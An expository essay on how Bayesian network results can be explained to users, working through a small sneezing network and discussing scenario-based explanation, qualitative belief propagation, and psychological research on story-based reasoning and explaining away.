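# Explaining Bayesian network inference to users: scenario-based explanations and qualitative belief propagation

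## Bayesian networks and what there is to explain

A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a graph of uncertain variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Together, the graph and tables determine the probability of every combination of values. A program can therefore calculate the probability of a disease from the symptoms a doctor enters, or of a fault from a technician's test result. The calculation follows the rules of probability, but it covers many combinations at once, so someone who sees only the resulting number cannot tell what produced it.

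Max Henrion and Marek Druzdzel of Carnegie Mellon University proposed two ways of explaining such a result in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1990). Qualitative belief propagation follows the effect of an observation from one variable to the next and records only whether each belief goes up or down. Scenario-based explanation compares the few most probable causal stories that fit the observations. Both are easiest to judge on a network small enough to work through by hand, such as the one in the paper.

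### The sneezing network

Harry is visiting someone for the first time and starts to sneeze. It may be a cold coming on, or an allergic reaction to a cat. Harry then notices small paw marks on the furniture, and a little later a small dog barks in the next room. How strongly should Harry believe in the cold at each point? Henrion and Druzdzel put this problem to people who reasoned aloud about it, and they also built a network for it, with seven variables that are each either true or false. "Cat" means that there is a cat about, and "dog" likewise. The arrows run from cause to effect:

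cat → allergy → sneezing ← cold

cat → paw marks ← dog → barking

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' values, and a variable without parents has only a prior probability, the belief in it before any evidence.

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | none | 0.08 |
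| Cat | none | 0.1 |
| Dog | none | 0.1 |
| Allergy | cat | 0.8 with a cat, 0 without |
| Sneezing | cold, allergy | 0.9 with either alone, 0.99 with both, 0 with neither |
| Paw marks | cat, dog | 0.55 with either alone, 0.775 with both, 0.1 with neither |
| Barking | dog | 0.5 with a dog, 0 without |

In the general definition that Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, give, the arrows may not form a cycle, and the probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table. For Harry's case:

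P(all seven) = P(cold) × P(cat) × P(dog) × P(allergy | cat) × P(sneezing | cold, allergy) × P(paw marks | cat, dog) × P(barking | dog)

The bar means "given". For example, the probability that there is a cat but no dog, that Harry has an allergy but no cold, and that there are sneezing and paw marks but no barking is 0.92 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.55 × 1, or about 0.033. This product, the factorised joint distribution, is valid because the missing arrows mean that a variable, given its parents, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. For instance, once we know whether Harry has a cold and whether he has an allergy, learning whether there is a cat doesn't change the probability of sneezing.

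Seven two-valued variables have 128 combinations, and nobody could sensibly estimate a probability for each. The tables above need fifteen entries, and Henrion and Druzdzel get those fifteen from only ten numbers, because they do not assess the tables for sneezing and paw marks row by row. They use a noisy-OR, a model of an effect with several causes in which each cause can produce the effect on its own. The number attached to each arrow is a causal strength, the probability that the cause, if present, suffices to bring about the effect. Cold and allergy each have a strength of 0.9 for sneezing. The effect fails to appear only if every cause that is present fails, and the model assumes that the failures are independent, so with both present the chance of no sneezing is 0.1 × 0.1 and the chance of sneezing is 0.99. In general:

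P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

with one factor for each cause that is present. If every strength were 1, this would be the "or" of ordinary logic.

A full table for n two-valued causes has 2ⁿ entries and a noisy-OR has n, so the saving grows quickly with the number of causes. Whether a noisy-OR fits real causes has to be tested. Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, compared the two on a network about root disease in apple trees. For one symptom, the loss of fine root hairs, a plant pathologist had assessed all 18 entries of the table. An extended noisy-OR with five numbers came within 0.15 of every entry, with a standard deviation of 0.06. These figures come from one expert and one symptom, though Henrion reports similar agreement for a second.

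Something other than a cat or a dog may have left the paw marks, and the modeller does not want to list every possibility. The model therefore includes a leak, the probability that the effect occurs when every cause in the model is absent, which here is 0.1. The leak works like an extra cause that is always present, so a cat alone gives a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and a cat and a dog together give 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.775. Leaks are still commonly used. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026), which estimates the security risks of small businesses, defines the leak in the same way.

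### Belief in the cold as evidence arrives

A finding is the observed value of a variable, and the findings together are the evidence. The target variable is the one whose probability the user asks about, here cold, and its posterior probability is its probability given the evidence. To compute it, one discards every combination that contradicts the evidence and calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to combinations with a cold.

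Before any evidence the probability of a cold is 0.08. That of an allergy is 0.1 × 0.8, also 0.08, so the two possible causes of sneezing start level. Once Harry sneezes, three possibilities are left:

- a cold and no allergy: 0.08 × 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.0662
- an allergy and no cold: 0.92 × 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.0662
- both: 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.99 = 0.0063

They add up to 0.1388. The two that include a cold add up to 0.0726, so the ratio is 0.523. This is slightly above one half because Harry may have both.

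The paw marks affect the probability of a cold through the cat. Allowing for the one-in-ten chance of a dog, the marks have a probability of 0.5725 if there is a cat and 0.145 if there is none, a ratio of almost four. They therefore make the combinations with a cat more probable, and in most of those an allergy alone explains the sneezing, so the probability of a cold drops to 0.267. Barking makes it certain that there is a dog, since nothing else in the model barks, and a dog could have left the marks by itself. The marks now have a probability of 0.775 with a cat and 0.55 without one, a ratio of only about 1.4. The combinations without a cat become more probable again, and in those only a cold can explain the sneezing, so the probability of a cold rises to 0.448.

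| Evidence so far | Cold | Allergy | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sneezing | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Sneezing, paw marks | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Henrion and Druzdzel print 0.44 for the final probability of a cold, and the leak almost certainly accounts for the difference. Their text treats the cat's strength of 0.5 as the chance of marks when all other causes are absent, including unmodelled ones. Combining this with the leak gives the 0.55 in the table. Henrion's apple-tree paper treats such a number as the chance of marks when the cat is present and the dog is not, with unmodelled causes still at work. The 0.5 then already includes the leak, a cat and a dog together give a 0.72 chance of marks, and the final probabilities are 0.443 for a cold and 0.557 for no cold, which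 round to the 0.44 and 0.56 in the 1990 paper. Druzdzel's lecture slides *Canonical Models* present both readings, credit one to Henrion and the other to Díez, and note that they are mathematically equivalent but require asking different questions of the expert who supplies the numbers.

### Why the number needs explaining

The barking raised the probability of a cold from 0.27 to 0.45, even though no arrow joins the dog to the cold and a barking dog does not cause colds. If Harry had never looked at the furniture, the barking would have left the probability at 0.52, its value after the sneezing. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020) single out two features that can mislead untrained users: evidence can travel against the direction of the arrows, and a new finding can make independent variables dependent or dependent variables independent.

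The usual evidence that professionals will not simply take the number on trust is a survey by Teach and Shortliffe (1981), *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. They asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer system that gives medical advice, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, which suggests that the physicians would accept mistakes more readily than unexplained advice. The sample was local and partly self-selected. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 came from a group of 149 physicians on Stanford's lists, of whom 41 per cent replied. Lacave and Díez cite this work as an experiment which showed that physicians are very reluctant to accept advice they do not understand.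 It was a questionnaire about attitudes, and nobody in it received any advice, so it is good evidence of what physicians said they wanted but weaker evidence of what they would do.

Early expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, could meet this demand. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, reasoned with if-then rules and could list the rules it had used. However, later work showed that its handling of uncertainty was inconsistent and liable to produce wrong results. A Bayesian network avoids that fault, but its calculations do not resemble the way people think, which Lacave and Díez call its main disadvantage. Henrion and Druzdzel ask, "Are we forced to choose between the unreliable and the inexplicable?" A program that imitates human reasoning would feel familiar but repeat well-documented human errors, while one that computes correctly would be opaque. Henrion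 and Druzdzel also doubted that rule-based programs reason more like people, since they found surprisingly little experimental evidence that rule-based schemes described human reasoning any better than probability did. They proposed keeping the calculation unchanged and presenting it in forms that people already use when they reason about uncertain things.

Henrion's orchard network suggests what users could gain from explanations. The plant pathologist had overestimated the value of a fungicide in some typical cases. The network gave a different result, and after examining its reasoning in detail, the expert accepted that result and revised the intuition. This is an anecdote about one person. An explanation good enough to change an expert's mind could also do so when the network is wrong, which is a reason to ask both how explanations work and whether users like them.

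### Model, evidence, reasoning

Lacave and Díez classify explanations by what they explain. One kind, explanation of the model, describes the network itself before it is applied to any particular case. QIQ, a prototype program by Henrion and Druzdzel, did this in sentences such as "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy." Builders can use such descriptions to check the network, and newcomers can use them to learn about the subject.

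Explaining the evidence means finding values for the unobserved variables that would account for what has been observed. The standard form is the most probable explanation, which *BayesL* (2025), a logical language for checking Bayesian networks, defines as the most probable assignment to all the variables given the evidence. After the barking is observed, the most probable explanation is a dog, a cat, an allergy and no cold, with a posterior probability of 0.55. That may be all Harry wants as a diagnosis, but it does not give the probability of a cold or explain why it has that value.

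An explanation of reasoning shows how the network gets from the evidence to its result. Lacave and Díez also include explanations of why an expected result did not appear and what the result would have been with other findings. An explanation can cover one variable and its neighbours or the whole path from the evidence to the target. Henrion and Druzdzel wanted to explain the whole path, and both of their methods are explanations of reasoning. Scenario-based explanation also draws on the explanation of evidence, since a scenario is an assignment of values, but it uses several scenarios and their probabilities to explain the resulting probability. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) later added the explanation of decisions, which covers whether the user knows enough to act and, if not, what else to find out.

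Explanations of reasoning also differ in whether they address a level of belief or a change in belief. Harry may ask why the probability of a cold is 0.45, or why it rose when the dog barked. The distinction is easy to miss because both questions ask "why", but an answer to one can be useless for the other. "Because the dog explains the paw marks" accounts for the rise. It doesn't explain why the cold ends up slightly less likely than not, which depends on the prior probabilities and on all three findings together.

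The word "confirms" has the same ambiguity in the philosophy of science. The encyclopedia entry *Confirmation Theory* distinguishes an incremental sense, in which evidence confirms a hypothesis by raising its probability, from an absolute sense, which concerns how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. The barking confirms the cold only in the incremental sense.

A change in belief also depends on where one starts. The paw marks took belief in the cold from 0.52 down to 0.27, but if Harry had heard the dog first, they would have taken it only from 0.52 to 0.45. The final level is the same in either order. So a statement like "the paw marks lowered belief in the cold by 25 points" is true only for one sequence of events. Henrion and Druzdzel describe the explanation of reasoning as an account of how beliefs change in the light of new evidence, and qualitative belief propagation fits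 that description. Their scenario-based explanations mostly explain the level of belief, so the two methods are only partly rivals.

### Fidelity and comprehensibility

An explanation of reasoning can fail because it misrepresents the calculation or because the user cannot use it. Fidelity is how closely an explanation's stated and implied content matches what the network computes. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, put fidelity first on their list of requirements. They concluded from it that a program should generate its explanations from the same knowledge it reasons with, because text written in advance by a programmer will stop matching the program as the program changes.

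*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divides fidelity into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if it is true to the model, and complete if it contains enough to compute the output from the input. "The barking made a cold more probable" is sound but very incomplete, because nobody could compute 0.45 from it. Any explanation short enough to read will be incomplete to some degree, so what readers infer from it matters as much as what it states. For example, two stories side by side, one with a cold and one without, may suggest even odds if they are shown without probabilities.

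Fidelity also means that an explanation matches the network, even where the network is wrong about the world. If 0.8 is much too high for the chance that a cat sets off Harry's allergy, a faithful explanation will reproduce the error, and a reader who knows about allergies may notice it.

Comprehensibility is how accurately a user can answer questions by applying an explanation. Markus and colleagues instead treat the word as a synonym for interpretability, which they define by the clarity and brevity of the explanation itself. The definition by performance comes from research on learned rules. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) defines a rule's comprehensibility for a group of people as their mean accuracy in classifying new cases with it, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. To test an explanation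 of the 0.45 in Harry's case, we could show it to someone, take it away, and ask how the barking would have changed belief in the cold if Harry had not seen the paw marks. The correct answer is that it would have had no effect. If most readers answer otherwise, the explanation has not conveyed how inference in the network works, however clear they found it.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes subjective understanding, or how well users feel they understand, from objective understanding. Researchers usually measure the first by questionnaire, while the second has to be tested with a task. Results also depend on the task. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of explanations for recommendations made to groups, participants did best at spotting errors and found it hard to answer counterfactual questions, about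 what would have happened under other conditions. The counterfactual questions took them nearly two minutes each, and the other tasks took under a minute. Part of the gap in accuracy is an artefact, because the error questions had only two possible answers and the others had at least four. Even so, a single score for comprehensibility is hard to interpret without knowing whether users had to give the direction of a change, its size, or what would have followed from different evidence.

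## How people reason about uncertain evidence

Henrion and Druzdzel arrived at their two forms of explanation by studying how people reason. They claim that people facing uncertain evidence either trace its effects from one event to the next or compare stories that would account for it. They also claim that an explanation is easier to understand when it follows the listener's way of thinking. If both claims hold, a program that computes probabilities should explain its results by tracing effects or comparing stories.

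Psychologists have plenty of evidence about how people reason, but much less about whether explanations in a familiar form improve understanding. The evidence about reasoning also complicates the case for such explanations, because the habits that make stories feel natural lead people into errors.

### Thinking aloud about Harry

In 1989 Druzdzel recorded people thinking aloud about uncertain situations and analysed what they said. In one task, Harry's visit, the subjects read that a cold and an allergy had seemed about equally unlikely beforehand, but they got no numbers. They said roughly how probable a cold was after the sneezing, and then how the paw marks and the barking should each change that belief.

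Most subjects found the questions fairly easy, and their answers agreed with the network's. They judged a cold about as likely as not after the sneezing, less likely after the paw marks, and more likely again after the barking. The network's probabilities at these three points are 0.52, 0.27 and 0.45. Subjects hardly ever used numbers, which Henrion and Druzdzel note is consistent with earlier work, including a study by Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988) in which expert physicians thought aloud about a risky clinical decision.

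Surprisingly, people reached these answers in two quite different ways. Some traced the effect of each finding from event to event. The barking suggests a dog, which would explain the paw marks. The marks are then weaker evidence of a cat, so an allergy becomes less likely and a cold becomes a more likely cause of the sneezing. More often, people put together a complete story, such as that Harry is sneezing because he has a cold, there is no cat and hence no allergy, and a dog explains both the marks and the barking. They could then judge how likely a cold was by comparing how likely the stories with and without one seemed.

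It is hard to know how strong this evidence is, because Henrion and Druzdzel do not report how many people took part or how many used each strategy. Druzdzel's *List of Publications* lists the full technical report under "limited circulation". The wording of the task may also have encouraged both strategies. It named two possible causes of the sneezing at the start, which gave people the beginnings of two stories, and it asked after each new finding how belief should change, which could lead people to trace the change. People might have reasoned differently about a problem with a dozen possible causes and all the evidence presented at once.

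Thinking aloud could change how people think. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* compared people's spoken reports with a computer's record of the information they looked up. Talking slowed people down but did not change which information they sought or how accurate their judgements were. In other experiments, thinking aloud changed accuracy even on tasks as simple as mental addition, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

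People can also reason without chains or stories. Curley, Browne and colleagues (1995) also used think-aloud records, and found that people construct arguments as they form their beliefs (*Arguments in the practical reasoning underlying constructed probability responses*). For example, someone can list reasons for and against a diagnosis of a cold without linking them in a chain or fitting them into one story.

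The importance of causes is the study's finding that agrees best with other research. In *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty* (1980), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether it is more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother has them, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter has them. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are equal. Many people saw this, but among those who did not, about three times as many favoured the inference from mother to daughter as the reverse. People evidently find an inference stronger when it runs from cause to effect. Stories therefore have an advantage over tracing, because a story can begin with the cat and end with the sneeze, whereas tracing has to begin with whatever Harry observed and usually work backwards first.

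### Jurors' stories

Much of the evidence that people reason by stories comes from research on juries. Jurors hear facts in whatever order witnesses give them, with gaps, and often can't tell what one statement means until they have heard others. According to the story model of Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors build a causal narrative of what happened, learn from the judge what each possible verdict requires, and choose the verdict that best fits their narrative. They should be more confident when their story is coherent, meaning complete, consistent and plausible, and when no rival story is equally coherent. The Open University's *Jury decision making* calls the story model the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

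*Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986) describes interviews in which people summarised the evidence as a story rather than as a list of points for each side. People who chose different verdicts told different stories, but their understanding of the verdicts did not differ systematically. Because an interviewer's questions may prompt someone to produce a story, Pennington and Hastie later tested memory instead. After reaching a verdict, people were more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind it, including sentences that nobody had presented to them. This suggests that they had built the story unprompted, though they could still have decided first and composed the story afterwards to justify the decision.

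To find out whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, changed how easy each story was to build. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. The prosecution always went first. Each side's statements came either in story order, the order in which the events had happened, or in witness order, as the witnesses had given them at the trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The percentages who chose murder were:

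| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59 | 78 |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31 | 63 |

The same hundred statements led 31 per cent of students to convict when arranged one way and 78 per cent when arranged another. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when they heard it in story order. This is good evidence that an easily built story affects what people conclude, as Henrion and Druzdzel's argument requires. If the order of the statements carries no information about the crime, the effect is also an error by the standard of probability, because the posterior probability of guilt should be the same in all four groups.

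The students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, whichever verdict they chose, although the story model implies that two coherent stories should leave a juror less sure than one. Pennington and Hastie admit that they had not predicted this, but take it as further evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters. An explanation that sets two stories side by side may therefore make readers surer of their conclusion when it should help them see how close the alternatives are.

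A weak story may even harm the side that tells it. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports conviction rates of 48 to 54 per cent when the defence offered a weak story and 42 to 45 per cent when it offered none. Hastie writes that a weak story is worse than no story at all, but acknowledges in a footnote that the difference was not statistically reliable, so the figures show at most that a weak story did not help.

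Stories do not account for every judgement. Hastie also reviews models in which jurors combine the evidence by a formula, and finds that those based on weighted averages have described jurors better than those based on Bayesian updating. Much seems to depend on when people have to answer. In later experiments on the story model, people who gave a single judgement at the end of the case behaved as the model predicts, while those who gave a judgement after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adjusting a running estimate. The difference is loosely like that between asking why belief in the cold is 0.45 and asking why it has just risen, but someone can adjust a running estimate without thinking about the dog, the cat or any other intermediate step.

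Trials also differ from most uses of a Bayesian network. Jurors' stories are about people's goals, actions and the consequences, whereas a network may model something without goals, such as a faulty pump. Pennington and Hastie expected people in other fields to summarise evidence in other causal forms, such as an engineer's mental model of a circuit or a physician's model of a patient's condition. Their results therefore support causal explanation in general more strongly than narrative explanation in particular.

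### Good stories and probable stories

A story usually becomes more convincing as someone adds causes and details that hold it together. Each addition also makes it less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, because every case in which A and B are both true is a case in which A is true:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*. In it, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They decided whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is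 a bank teller.

Another of their experiments is closer to explanation by stories. One group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high. The invasion provided a cause for the break, which made it easier to imagine, even though the first question already covered a break for any reason.

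A reader of an explanation about Harry could make the same mistake. After the barking, the story in which a cat caused an allergy, there is a dog and Harry has no cold has a probability of 0.55. The statement that there is a cat has a higher probability, 0.62, because it also covers the cases in which Harry has a cold. Yet the full story may well seem more probable because it explains the sneezing, while the statement about the cat alone does not.

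Another reason coherence is a poor guide to probability is that opposite stories can both be coherent. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* fed jurors' stories into ECHO, a program that accepts or rejects statements according to how well they fit together, and the program reached the same verdicts as the jurors. Linking the stories to the inconsistent trial testimony made two jurors' stories more coherent, even though those jurors had reached very different verdicts. Jurors who rely on coherence can therefore feel that the testimony supports them well, whatever verdict they reach.

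People make a further error when they reason from a story they have accepted. Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, found that when people use an explanation they have inferred to predict something else, they treat it as certainly true or certainly false. Someone who decides that the allergy is the more likely cause of Harry's sneezing would then be sure there is a cat, since nothing else in this network causes the allergy. But the network gives a 38 per cent chance that there is no cat.

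### Explaining away by too little

Tracing has its own typical error, which is to adjust too little when explaining away, the step that decides Harry's case. In explaining away, belief in one cause of an observed effect falls when another cause becomes more probable. Suppose Harry is sneezing and a test then shows for certain that he has an allergy. The probability of a cold should fall from 0.52 to 0.09, almost to where it was before he sneezed. A person who lowers it to 0.3 has made only about half the necessary change.

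In experiments, people repeatedly adjust their judgements too little, and sometimes not at all. In *Do People Reason Rationally about Causally Related Events?* (2016), Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie had people learn about three related events by watching many cases, then asked how probable one event was given the others. Their judgements generally changed in the right direction when they should have changed, but explaining away was one of the tasks on which they fell short. This agrees with Druzdzel's think-aloud study, in which subjects had to give only the direction of each change, which people mostly get right.

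Bob Rehder, in *Independence and Dependence in Human Causal Reasoning* (2014), found a related error. People learned which variables caused which in an invented version of a field such as the weather or the economy. Even when two causes were unrelated and nobody had observed their common effect, people tended to think one cause more likely if the other was present. That would be like taking a cat's presence as a sign that Harry has a cold before he has sneezed. Someone with this tendency will also explain away too little, since the belief that causes go together works against the belief that they compete.

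Rehder and Michael Waldmann later compared people who had only read a description of the causal relations with people who had also seen data those relations generated. *Failures of Explaining Away and Screening Off in Described Versus Experienced Causal Learning Scenarios* (2017) reports that people who had only read the description made larger errors. Explanations of networks are usually descriptions, and telling people which causes produce which effects does not seem to be enough to make them reason correctly about those causes.

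Part of the shortfall may come from how people understand the numbers. Tešić (2020), in *Explanation and argument*, examined two such misunderstandings, and both are easiest to see in a simplified case. Take two independent causes with the same prior probability p, each certain to produce the effect, and let nothing else produce it. Then

P(cause | effect) = p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 / (2 − p)

and once we learn that the other cause is present, the probability returns to p. With p at 0.08 it should fall from 0.52 to 0.08. With p at 0.5 it should fall only from 0.67 to 0.50, so an experiment with common causes leaves much less room for explaining away to show itself.

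Some people, on learning that the effect has occurred, seem to split the whole probability equally between the two causes. Tešić calls this the diagnostic split. It ignores the possibility that both causes are present, which hardly matters when they are rare. But when each cause has a prior probability of 0.5, the split gives 0.50 instead of 0.67. Someone who then learns that the other cause is present and correctly answers 0.50 will appear not to have explained anything away. Other people do not change their answer at all because they treat a probability as a fixed tendency of a physical thing, as if a coin's chance of having landed heads stayed at one half whatever they learned about the result.

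Tešić tested these ideas in three experiments with stories about coins, balls drawn from containers and guests at a dinner party, varying the prior probabilities and, in the last experiment, using three causes. People again explained away too little. Their answers gave some support to both ideas and varied widely from person to person. An average adjustment that is too small can therefore include some people who reason correctly and others who do not adjust at all, and an explanation that helps one group may be useless to the other.

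### What a program can correct

Henrion and Druzdzel knew that psychologists had studied stories mostly as a source of bias. They reply that a program can still use stories but take over the judgments of probability that people make badly. It calculates how probable each story is, selects the most probable ones and presents them so that they give "a reasonable guide to the relative probabilities of interest".

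Using a program to generate the stories avoids some of these errors. Henrion and Druzdzel warn that a person who overlooks a likely story, or misjudges its probability relative to the others, can end up with a severe bias. A program that has searched the network properly will not miss a likely story, and it calculates each story's probability from the same tables as the answer. The order in which the evidence arrived does not affect its results. It also avoids the conjunction fallacy, because each event added to a story multiplies the story's probability by a number no greater than one.

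But the program controls only what it displays, not how readers interpret it. Someone who sees a detailed story with 0.55 printed beside it may remember the story and forget the number, or may treat 0.55 as high enough to count the story as true. The conjunction fallacy and the habit that Johnson describes both arise when readers interpret the display. The recording in the experiment on story order gave students sound evidence, and a program that selects its stories correctly does the same for its readers, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

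Tracing has a different limitation, which is that it correctly shows the direction of each change in belief but not its size. It can correct a reader who assumes that a house with a dog probably has a cat too. That reader may be right about real houses, in which case the explanation has usefully exposed an assumption of the network. But tracing cannot correct a reader who adjusts too little. The barking should lower belief in the cat from 0.82 to 0.62, yet the statement that the dog weakens the evidence for a cat would be equally true if belief fell only to 0.80. Adjusting too little is the most common error in explaining away, so showing only directions leaves most of the problem unsolved.

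### Whether a familiar form helps

The claim that an explanation works better when it matches the listener's way of thinking has been tested much less. Henrion and Druzdzel call this match the essence of effective explanation and turn directly to how people think. A weak version of the claim is true, because people learn little from an explanation in an unfamiliar notation. Memory experiments also show that people understand and recall a story better when it follows the usual order of events. But the argument requires that people reach more accurate conclusions about probabilities when an explanation imitates their own reasoning, which is a stronger claim.

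Some of the best support for that comes from another problem by Tversky and Kahneman. In a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says that it was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The probability that the cab was Blue is

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

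The typical answer is 0.80, which ignores how few cabs are Blue. Tversky and Kahneman then changed one sentence to say that the two companies were the same size but Green cabs were involved in 85 per cent of the accidents. The calculation stays the same, but the figure now suggests a cause, perhaps that Green drivers are careless. People took it into account, and their typical answer moved towards the correct 0.41, though it was still too high. So people may use a number they would otherwise neglect if it suggests a cause. The experiment changed the problem rather than explaining a result that a program had already computed, so it supports the claim only indirectly.

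It is also unclear whose way of thinking a program should match. People working on the same task in the think-aloud study used two different strategies, and individuals differed widely in the experiments on explaining away. Henrion and Druzdzel would leave much of the choice to users, whom they consider generally the best judges of their own preferences and interests. That is reasonable for preferences, but people can prefer an explanation and still answer questions wrongly after reading it.

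In a later jury experiment on the story model, the ease with which people could build each side's story again affected their verdicts, even though people in all conditions remembered the evidence equally well. An experiment testing whether stories help people understand a network would therefore have to include cases in which the story that is easier to follow is the less probable one.

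## Qualitative belief propagation

To work out whether each belief rises or falls along the path from a finding to the target, a program needs a sign for every arrow in the network and rules for combining signs. It also needs a separate rule for two causes of the same observed effect, because no arrow joins them.

The signs come from Wellman's (1988) doctoral thesis, *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty*, about a program that discards clearly inferior medical treatment plans before anyone weighs the difficult choices. Wellman wanted statements that hold for a broad class of patients. The exact effect of a heart drug varies from patient to patient, but its direction is much more consistent. A qualitative probabilistic network has signs on its arrows instead of probability tables. People can supply the signs directly, or a program can derive them from the tables of an ordinary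 Bayesian network, as it must to explain that network.

### The sign of an influence

Take an arrow from A to B, where both variables are either true or false, and write a for "A is true". A has a positive influence on B if

P(b | a, y) ≥ P(b | not-a, y) for every y

where y is any combination of values of B's other parents. With ≤ in place of ≥ the influence is negative, and with = it is zero. If the direction depends on y, or nobody knows it, the sign is "?", for unknown. A cat raises the probability of paw marks from 0.1 to 0.55 when there is no dog and from 0.55 to 0.775 when there is one, so its influence is positive. The other five arrows in the sneezing network are positive too.

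The definition is strict because the inequality must hold for every y. A cause that usually raises the probability of an effect but lowers it in one unusual combination gets a "?". Wellman rejects the looser definition, that A raises the probability of B on average, because a user may know which combination applies, and the average may then have the wrong sign. The sign ≥ also allows equality, so a "positive" influence never lowers belief but may not raise it. Henrion and Druzdzel note this in passing, but their method produces sentences about increases and reductions, so it can report a change that did not happen when a table contains ties.

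Variables with more than two values need an order, such as low, medium and high, and a definition of what it means for higher values to become more probable. Wellman uses first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that the probability of reaching at least a given level does not fall, whichever level one picks. For any a₁ higher than a₂:

P(B ≥ b₀ | a₁, y) ≥ P(B ≥ b₀ | a₂, y) for every b₀ and y

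Suppose Harry's sneezing could be absent, occasional or constant. The probabilities of these levels are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without a cold, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 with one. A cold raises the probability of at least occasional sneezing from 0.3 to 0.9 and that of constant sneezing from 0.1 to 0.4, so its influence is positive. If the probabilities with a cold were instead 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, the probability of at least occasional sneezing would still rise to 0.9, but that of constant sneezing would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. The sign would then be unknown, even though Harry would still sneeze more with a cold under most ways of averaging the three levels.

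Comparing averages would give an answer in that case, but it could depend on the scale. Stochastic dominance holds exactly when the average rises on every scale that keeps the values in the same order, so it doesn't matter whether a laboratory reports calcium in ordinary or logarithmic units. Wellman also proves that a weaker comparison of the two distributions would either disagree with the definition for true-or-false variables or prevent signs from combining along a path.

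### Combining signs

Along a path, signs multiply. If A affects C only through B, and all three are true or false, the effect of A on C is the product of two differences:

P(c | a) − P(c | not-a) = [P(b | a) − P(b | not-a)] × [P(c | b) − P(c | not-b)]

If Harry has no cold, a cat raises the probability of an allergy by 0.8 and an allergy raises the probability of sneezing by 0.9, so a cat raises the probability of sneezing by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, so a program can work out the direction of the effect from the signs alone.

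| Multiply | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

Where several paths lead from one variable to another, the program multiplies along each path and adds the results.

| Add | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

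Multiplying two definite signs gives a definite sign, but adding + to − gives "?", because the net sign depends on which effect is larger. Wellman's example is the heart drug digitalis. It reduces electrical conduction in the heart, which slows the heartbeat and so benefits patients whose hearts beat too fast. It also increases the heart muscle's tendency to fire on its own, which makes a life-threatening rhythm more likely. The path through conduction has a positive effect on the patient's welfare and the other path has a negative one, so the signs alone don't determine whether to give the drug.

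Wellman's own method answers a question about two variables by removing the others from the graph one at a time, reversing arrows where necessary. The method is sound, but it discards the intermediate variables that an explanation has to mention. It also loses information, because reversing an arrow and then reversing it back can turn signs elsewhere in the graph into "?". Henrion and Druzdzel therefore left the graph unchanged and passed signs from neighbour to neighbour, as some of the people who thought aloud about Harry had done.

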